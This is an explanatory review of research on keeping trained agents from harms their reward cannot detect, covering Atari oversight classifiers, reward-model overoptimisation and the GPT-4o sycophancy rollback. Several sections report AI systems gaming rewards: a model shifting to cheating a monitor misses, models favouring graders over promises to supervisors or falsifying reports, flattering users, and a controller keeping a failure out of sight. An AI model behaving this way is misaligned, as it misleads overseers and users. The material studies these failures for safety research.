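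Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other kinds of agent, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The agent itself never became reliable. For comparison, Saunders and colleagues gave another agent large penalties without blocking it. In Pong the penalty was bigger than anything it could win in a game, yet it went on causing occasional catastrophes. To find out why, they counted how often the blocked Pong agent attempted one after it had mastered the game, with its learning switched on or off:

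| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per episode, learning on | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| With some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the action it rated highest | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random exploration while the agent kept learning didn't help, so exploration can't be the main cause of the catastrophes. Stopping the learning did help, which suggests that the agent was forgetting what it had learned. In the fully trained agent, the probability of a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and three in ten. The lasting safety came from the Blocker, which had stopped learning and so couldn't forget.

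The method worked less well in Road Runner, where an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by going on to the harder second one. An early Blocker kept deaths low until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker let this through, presumably because its training data contained nothing like it, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The reward strengthened the one way of dying that the Blocker didn't recognise, just as it would strengthen a theft that a predictor missed. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

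They also worked out why the scheme would be hard to extend. The person's time is

time per judgement × judgements per catastrophe seen × catastrophes needed

which for Pong was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The middle number was low because a beginner blunders often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it rose to about 100,000, and at that rate collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. So the better an agent already behaves, the longer it takes to train a predictor on its mistakes.

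### What later work found

Later work found limits in both designs. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested agents in environments they had not trained in, and some that had performed perfectly in training failed dangerously. A blocking classifier and averaging over several networks both reduced catastrophes considerably in simple grid worlds, but similar methods made no significant difference in CoinRun, a more varied video game. Disagreement among the networks still helped predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, so a system could at least use it to decide when to call a person.

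Researchers disagree about whether replaying disasters more often is enough. Lipton and colleagues tried it on the main network and saw no improvement over a plain DQN. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) adds a learned model of the environment's dynamics to a classifier trained on human judgements. It keeps safe and unsafe records in separate buffers and oversamples the unsafe ones, which effectively reduces forgetting, according to its appendix.

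A danger model can also forget. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) describes this happening in an earlier method, which infers forbidden areas from demonstrations and revises its inference as the agent improves. By the thirtieth round, the network had lost part of what it had learned, and the agent entered the forbidden area again. The paper proposes storing points from the forbidden areas and continuing to train the network on them, much as Lipton and colleagues did with their danger buffer.

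Later work in robotics extends the Blocker's approach. For example, *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an agent that decides when to interrupt a robot, what the robot should do instead and when to hand back control, while a person remains ready to take over. This agent keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, whereas the Blocker is a classifier that is frozen after training. Continued learning should help the agent handle new mistakes, but it also means the agent can forget what it learned earlier.

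### Death without a penalty

The experiments closest to Byrnes's proposal come from a group at the Rochester Institute of Technology, who study agents that receive no penalty for dying. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated pavement beside a road. An agent that steps into the road dies, which ends the episode with a reward of zero. The only reward is at a distant goal, which a standard learner never finds, so it receives zero whether it dies or survives.

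The researchers showed a memory network 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching the road and 38 of it moving elsewhere. The network then compared the learner's last few views with these examples to estimate the probability *p* that the learner was approaching the road. The learner received a penalty proportional to *p* only when *p* exceeded a threshold.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with 26 demonstrations and a network they froze before the learner started. Over the last 200 episodes, learners with the best threshold, 0.6, survived for an average of 142 steps, compared with 117 for the standard learner. The environment contributed almost nothing to the reward, so the difference must come from the frozen network's penalties. This is upstream generalisation with the gate permanently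 closed, and the avoidance was still present at the end of training.

The effect is modest and based on five runs per condition. The agent didn't learn to reach the goal reliably. The demonstrations also showed the same death that the learner had to avoid, so the penalty only had to generalize to new views of the same road. The experiment didn't include a learner that began with a downstream aversion and lost it.

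An earlier, cruder version of the method gave the agent a small penalty at every step, and a larger one when the view resembled danger. Those agents survived for only 44 steps, because they learned to stop the penalties by dying early. An upstream predictor with a low background level of fear could therefore cause the harm it is meant to prevent, unless the agent has some safe state in which the fear is zero.

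The effect of the threshold is unclear. The 2025 paper argues that a low threshold makes an agent timid because anything slightly similar to the demonstrations triggers a penalty. The 2026 paper argues that a low threshold triggers too few penalties and a high one triggers them almost constantly. The 2025 explanation fits the formula, in which raising the threshold can never add penalties. In both papers, average survival was best at a threshold of 0.6.

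A second test used a racing game in which touching the grass ended the episode without a penalty. Agents trained to fear driving off the road did worse there, lasting 18 steps at a threshold of 0.6, against 33 for the standard learner. Rewarding agents when their driving resembled staying in the middle of the lane raised survival to as much as 88 steps, though the cars covered less of the track. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that avoidance training doesn't suit a task of staying on a path. That may be right, but they drew this conclusion after seeing the results, and staying off the grass sounds like a task for avoidance. They also note that their network can't unlearn a fear, even when the environment contradicts it.

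### Remembering a danger when the task changes

An agent can stop avoiding a harm when it moves to a new task, even if the harm is fully visible. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm carry out a series of tasks, such as turning a tap and pressing a button, near a coffee mug that it must not tip over. The environment reported every violation, so no learned danger model was involved. When the task changed from the tap to the button, an agent trained with constrained policy optimisation, a standard safe-learning algorithm, suddenly committed many more violations. The same thing happened when the button task returned, although the rule about the mug had never changed.

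Coursey and colleagues prevented these spikes by subtracting the violations from the reward and discouraging changes to network weights that mattered for earlier jobs. But that learner completed only 14% of its jobs, compared with 85% for the learner that forgot. An arm that does very little also tips over few mugs, so some of the improvement may come from inactivity rather than memory.

In a side experiment, Coursey and colleagues compared two ways of penalizing violations in a running task with a speed limit. Subtracting the violations from the reward brought the total cost down to 393, while adding them to the network's training loss left it at 6,423. The added loss term apparently did nothing, since the results for reward, forgetting and cost match those of the same learner with no penalty to the last digit, although Coursey and colleagues suggest that the term was too weak. A recorded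 violation added to the loss as a plain number doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it gives training no direction in which to adjust them. Subtracting the violation from the reward does affect training, because the learner then prefers actions that avoid it.

### Danger models and unfamiliar dangers

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning now get labels from many sources besides recorded accidents. *OSIL* (2026) learns a cost from whole sequences of behaviour that someone has marked as undesirable, without being told which step was at fault. Other methods infer what is forbidden from what experts never do, but this can produce less safe behaviour than no safety training. In one navigation task in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), a learner with no safety training had a cost of 51 on the paper's pessimistic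 measure, while four methods that learn from demonstrations had costs between 63 and 78. The paper's own method reduced the cost to 37 but gave up most of the reward. In another task, all five methods improved on the learner with no safety training.

Even with good labels, a model takes time to learn to predict harm well. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model of hazards in a simulated maze recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous states after its first 30,000 steps, and needed about 500,000 to become competent. Such errors also affect formal guarantees. In *ProSh* (2025), Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli prove a limit on the expected harm during training for an agent whose actions pass through a learned filter, but the limit depends on how accurately a network estimates future harm.

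In tests with new dangers, agents often still receive a signal when they cause harm. The agents in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, face unfamiliar arrangements of obstacles but receive a cost signal when they run into one. They have to learn quickly from this penalty, which an agent would not get for a harm its reward function cannot detect.

Robot builders have come closer to the design Byrnes describes, with a danger predictor that reads a learned world model. Their "latent safety filters" take as input the compressed description, or latent state, that a world model forms from camera images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses such a filter to prevent failures that are hard to specify by hand. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user choose, while the robot is running, any image of what it should avoid.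 The filter then treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to that image exceeds a calibrated threshold. These filters override the robot's actions but aren't part of its reward, so they can keep it out of danger without changing what it has learned to pursue.

The filter's ability to recognise hazards depends on what the latent state preserves. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests this with a moving ball and a block that appears only in the camera image. In two of three latent states, almost every safe action was grouped with a hazardous one. In the third, which the researchers designed for safety, fewer than half were. When all three filters were set to miss the same share of hazards, the filter using the third state refused about half as many safe actions as the others.

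The test also shows how an average can hide a blind spot. A filter that couldn't detect the block still met its overall limit on missed hazards, but it missed a much larger share of the hazards the block caused. If the limit is 5% and the block causes a tenth of all hazards, a filter could miss half of the block's hazards and still pass, provided it caught all the others.

An agent may even favor actions that keep a harm undetected. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a simulated vehicle can overheat on a hot plate, but an ordinary camera shows the burn only after the vehicle has driven off. With a world model trained on that camera alone, the safety controller kept the vehicle on the plate because leaving made the failure visible. When the researchers added an infrared camera, the controller accelerated off the plate before the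 vehicle overheated.

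## Language models in training and in use

People can't grade everything a language model writes during training, so companies that build chatbots have for years used a learned predictor as a source of reward. People compare pairs of answers to a sample of requests and pick the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Its score then serves as the reward while the language model is trained on requests whose answers nobody has judged.

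If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers, the usual formula for the prediction is

chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the recorded choices. Suppose people marked down an answer that recommended a dangerous combination of medicines (X). During training, the language model recommends a different dangerous combination in an answer that nobody reads (Y). If the reward model has picked up what the two answers have in common, it gives Y a low score, and the language model learns from that score as it would from a person's judgment. This process is called upstream generalisation and is already in commercial use.

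Developers usually freeze the reward model while the language model trains. An unjudged answer keeps its low score however often the language model produces it, because the lack of a judgment never counts as approval. The score can change only when people judge new answers and developers train the reward model again. The reward also can't change the predictor, because the two networks have separate weights. This meets another of the conditions for lasting avoidance.

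The arrangement differs from Byrnes's in two ways. In his account, an innate detector overrides the predictor when a spider is in plain view, but often nothing overrides a reward model that scores an obviously bad answer highly. His predictor also takes the agent's own beliefs as input, whereas an ordinary reward model takes only the answer, so a lie that looks exactly like the truth gets the same score as the truth. The reward is therefore still "behaviourist" in his sense, even though it generalises.

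### How far a judgement carries

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of request and tested them on another. They built 69 of these pairings, which they call distribution shifts. The reward model had to pick which of two answers followed the instruction better, so guessing would be right half the time.

Some of the transfer was impressive. After training on Python programming, a reward model based on LLaMA, a language model with 30 billion parameters, picked the better answer to 84% of questions about American history. Training on easy pattern puzzles gave a result of 75% on much harder ones. (The paper calls that figure accuracy in one place, and in another a share of the accuracy that direct training on hard puzzles would give.)

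More carefully designed tests suggested that the reward model had not learned to judge whether an answer follows instructions. In some requests, the user forbade a certain kind of answer but mentioned that the responder would get $100 for giving it. The reward model often scored the forbidden answer higher. It also favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues compared its choices with a crude rule that picks whichever answer the original language model assigned a higher probability as text. The reward model's choices matched that rule on 70% of the test examples and matched the correct answer on only 66%.

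They suggest, on evidence they call weak, that training on judgements relies most on features that were already prominent in the text the model first learned from, such as what a helpful or agreeable person would say. If they are right, a penalty for X spreads to cases that are grouped with X in internet text, which may not be the cases the developers had in mind. Larger models did better on unfamiliar subjects but no better, on average, on the tests designed to expose such mistakes. Seven training methods were compared on 15 of the hardest shifts between training and test data. The best method scored close to chance or below it on six of them.

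The models in these tests are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reward models. One of the paper's warnings still applies to models of any size. A reward model that is right on average may be good enough for grading, but one used to train another model has to be right in the worst case too, because training searches for high-scoring answers and will find the ones scored highly by mistake.

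### Training hard against a frozen reward model

Researchers call the result over-optimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising, while the quality it was supposed to measure first improves and then declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained other, mostly smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of these reward models and scored its answers with the original reward model.

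The simplest way to optimise is to write *n* answers and keep the one that scores highest. Let *d* be the distance the policy has moved from the original language model, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The true score then followed

true score = d · (α − β · d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, numbers chosen only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

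| Distance *d* from the original model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.25 |

The gain is largest at a distance of 2 and falls to zero at 4. Beyond that, the answers are worse than before any optimisation. With reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces *d* inside the brackets, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it is largest. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after trying up to 1,000 answers per request, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

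Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score began to fall later. Training reward models on more pairwise judgements also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model had little effect on over-optimisation, though the experiments compared only two sizes.

Training pushes a language model towards the errors of a frozen reward model, because answers that the reward model overrates earn more reward than answers it rates correctly, whereas an animal with a closed gate comes across its predictor's errors by accident. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers were always better in the judged sample, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

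The decline in true reward is common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues ran about 30,000 tests in small simulated worlds, each with a true reward and an imperfect substitute. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the tests. A decline was less likely when the substitute was close to the true reward. The tests did not involve language models, and the researchers generated the rewards at random, so the figure can't be carried over to commercial training.

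A recent theorem gives a limit on how far it makes sense to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with spread σ. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of judged pairs and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit, and it risks making the answers worse. Extra judgements do raise it, but very slowly. Going from 600 judged pairs to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40%.

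They tested the formula over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The best gain they could reach followed √log M closely (R² between 0.97 and 0.99), although log M without the square root fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. When they added random errors that reversed about a third of the judgements, R² fell to about 0.95 to 0.96. They chose among answers a language model had already written and did not train one, so the result still needs checking in full training and with human judges.

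In upstream generalisation, a reward model can therefore extend people's judgements to answers they never saw, but only over a limited distance. To extend them much further, people have to supply a great many new judgements.

### Reopening the gate

Fresh judgements can also help if people judge the answers the language model is giving now, because the new reward model then learns about the errors that the language model has begun to exploit. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β · d · log k to the true score. Going from 16 rounds to 32 would therefore help no more than going from one to two. They assumed, without testing it, that α and β stay the same from round to round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, repeats this conclusion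 and adds that over-optimisation also occurs with training methods that use no separate reward model.

New judgements may also fail to change the reward model enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to retrain a reward model on the bad habits that a language model had developed in clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's accuracy on its usual test went from 78.48% to 78.61%, and the language model kept exploiting it. Separate penalties, which the researchers updated whenever they discovered a new habit, worked better. Without them, the habits spread to most answers and even to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. But researchers can add such a penalty only after a habit has appeared in the model's writing.

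*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes another design, in which the reward model receives the language model's internal activity as input, so that the reward can adapt as the language model changes. In one of its examples, a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper argues that the language model's internal activity can distinguish such answers from normal ones. This design is closer to Byrnes's than an ordinary reward model is, because part of the agent's state affects its reward. The objections to training on internal readings also apply to it.

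### Penalising only the cheating a monitor can see

When automatic tests supply the reward, developers can add a monitor that subtracts reward when it detects cheating on the tests, but it will miss some kinds of cheating. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, so their experiment closely matches the problem of how an agent could keep avoiding harms that its reward function cannot detect.

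Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on arithmetic puzzles that it had to answer in code. The model could earn full reward by solving the puzzle or by cheating in one of three ways, only one of which the monitor could detect. At the start, it cheated in 4.7% of its attempts. Without a penalty for detected cheating, it learned to cheat in the detectable way in most attempts. With the penalty, detectable cheating vanished, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating, but one of the undetectable kinds grew from 1.6% of attempts to about 26%. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

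If any reluctance spread from the punished kind of cheating to the unpunished kinds, it did not last. The theft example suggests this would happen, since undetected cheating brought a gain every time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same survey, describes this as a general tendency, in which strong optimisation pushes a model towards differences that its evaluator cannot detect.

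The same pattern appeared in six simpler environments with a much smaller model. In one, four emphasis words earned extra reward, but the monitor recognised only three. After training with penalties for flagged answers, the model consistently used the fourth. Leaving flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them also produced high rates of undetectable cheating.

The result depends on the monitor missing some cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the arithmetic environment, tested penalties with a detector that could catch every kind of cheating, because all cheating in that version of the environment involved tampering with a file. Cheating fell below 20%, and the model, which was not the one Ward and colleagues used, remained good at the task. Ward and colleagues also chose settings in which penalties fail, so their 26% is not an estimate of how often this happens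 in ordinary training.

Their own remedy does not change the reward. They add two small sets of new parameters to the network. When the monitor flags an attempt, they update only the first set on it; otherwise they update both. After training, they delete the first set. This technique is called gradient routing, and one of Byrnes's commenters had suggested it for keeping desires separate from beliefs. They also train the second set by itself on programming problems that offer no chance to cheat.

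Before the deletion, the model used the detectable kind of cheating in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, the combined rate of all kinds of cheating was close to zero, and the model's solve rate on puzzles where cheating was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Deleting parameters that nothing had been routed into left cheating at about 22%, so the monitor's information did contribute to the reduction.

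The undetected kinds may have disappeared partly because the model was never pushed towards them. It could already earn its reward through detectable cheating, so it gained little by trying another kind. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the simpler environments the model kept using undetectable cheating throughout training, and deletion still removed much of it. Perhaps the deleted parameters had learned something general about cheating, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak. If this explanation is correct, the two kinds of cheating share features inside the policy, and the result is downstream generalisation. The effect lasts because training ends when the developers delete the parameters, so no later reward can undo it. The method fails if what the network learns from detected cheating has too little in common with undetected cheating.

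A monitor can also lose accuracy because developers train against it. *hacktrace* (2026) compares two detectors used as penalties while a model learned to write code. A simple classifier based on word frequencies became unreliable as training went on, while a learned component that the paper calls a head stayed accurate. Late in training, the estimated chance of ranking a cheating attempt above an honest one was between 8% and 78% for the classifier and between 85% and 100% for the head. The ranges are wide because most of the remaining cheating came from a few training runs.

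Two other detectors, which were not used in that training, scored 89% and 78% of the same cheating attempts above one half. This gives some support to Nanda's view that another tool may still work after training has spoiled the first, and to Schoen's advice to keep one in reserve. However, these detectors would have made poor penalties, because they also scored 17% and 9% of honest attempts above one half.

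Ward and colleagues cite *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study of training with deception probes, as one of the works showing that including a monitor's verdict in the reward can reinforce misbehaviour the monitor does not detect. Deception probes read a model's internal activity, but the monitors in Ward and colleagues' own experiments read only its output, so those experiments don't show whether routing would protect a probe.

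### Learning what the grader wants

A model that has learned not to lie behaves the same as one that has learned only that graders penalise lies, as long as both expect a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the paper in July 2026.

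They begin with two copies of one model and train each on invented news articles, textbooks and research papers. The first copy's documents imply that graders reward one style of programming and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy's documents imply the reverse. Neither copy is told anything about graders in the test itself, where it might be suspicious of the information. The measure is

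grader gap = how often the first copy uses the first style − how often the second copy does

If the first copy used that style 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 70 points. A model that always sided with the leadership would have a gap of −100 points, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with somebody else's, because a model that believed only that graders like the style might conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

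Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed small when the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, so a general increase in obedience doesn't explain the growth in the grader gap. But if the model had favoured graders from the start, the grader gap could have grown partly because later versions absorbed the documents more thoroughly. The other gaps would still have stayed small in that case.

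The same dependence appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended strongly on whether its documents said that graders reward honesty or finishing the task. The documents affected the early version much less. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports, gave a similar result.

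The researchers checked the method on models whose inclinations they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. This version's gap was 86 points for one programming style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, consistent with Redwood's impression that it had adopted cheating less fully. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), notes that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them, so reading its written reasoning would not be enough to detect them.

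These results favour the view that reinforcement learning teaches a model partly about detection. If the model had simply come to regard broken promises as bad, its beliefs about graders should have made little difference. But the tests give the model unusually definite beliefs and force it to choose between authorities, which ordinary use seldom does. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model gets, and the measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues conclude, much as Byrnes argues about punishing theft, that penalising misbehaviour may change what the model believes about the reward without changing its preferences.

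### Avoidance from pretraining

The three-weight learner starts with no preference about spiders and learns everything from reward. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human text, in which people condemn theft and mostly answer questions truthfully, so it avoids many harms before it receives any reward. This kind of avoidance never depended on expecting a penalty, so the absence of a penalty doesn't contradict it.

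Reinforcement learning can still gradually remove a model's tendency to avoid a harmful act if the act earns reward and the model sometimes tries it. *Countdown-Code* shows the importance of the second condition. When the researchers removed examples of cheating from the data they used before reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero for the whole run, although it would have earned reward.

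Keeping a model close to its original behaviour only partly protects its tendency to avoid harms the reward function cannot detect. Suppose the original model would do something harmful once in a thousand attempts. Training that makes the model do it every time requires a KL divergence of at least log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the original. A limit of 1 prevents this but still allows the model to do it in up to 22% of attempts. Pretraining also gives models inclinations that developers don't want, such as the preference Clymer and colleagues found for disobeying in return for $100.

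### A flattering update

Most language models also stop learning when their developers release them, so any fading would have to happen during training. A conversation can affect what the model says later in it, but it doesn't change the weights. But developers do replace released models, and what happens in use can influence the next version.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Like earlier updates, this one involved further training. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

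That signal is useful for many faults, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people can enjoy flattery, and any harm comes later, when nobody is rating the answer. In its first statement, reproduced on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It initially concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. An upstream penalty for flattery, like the fear of the spider in the shed, gives no protection once another part of the reward outweighs it.

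Before the release, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model tested for flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other signals were positive, a decision it later called wrong.

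The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user reports and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. People at the company noticed the problem partly by looking at user feedback as a whole, although individual user ratings had contributed to it as part of the reward.

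OpenAI then said that it would add evaluations for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer an early trial to users who wanted to give direct feedback. It would also let behaviour problems such as deception or an unreliable personality block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. These measures make some undetected harms detectable before an update goes out, but OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations won't catch everything and that it will find some problems only once people are using the model.
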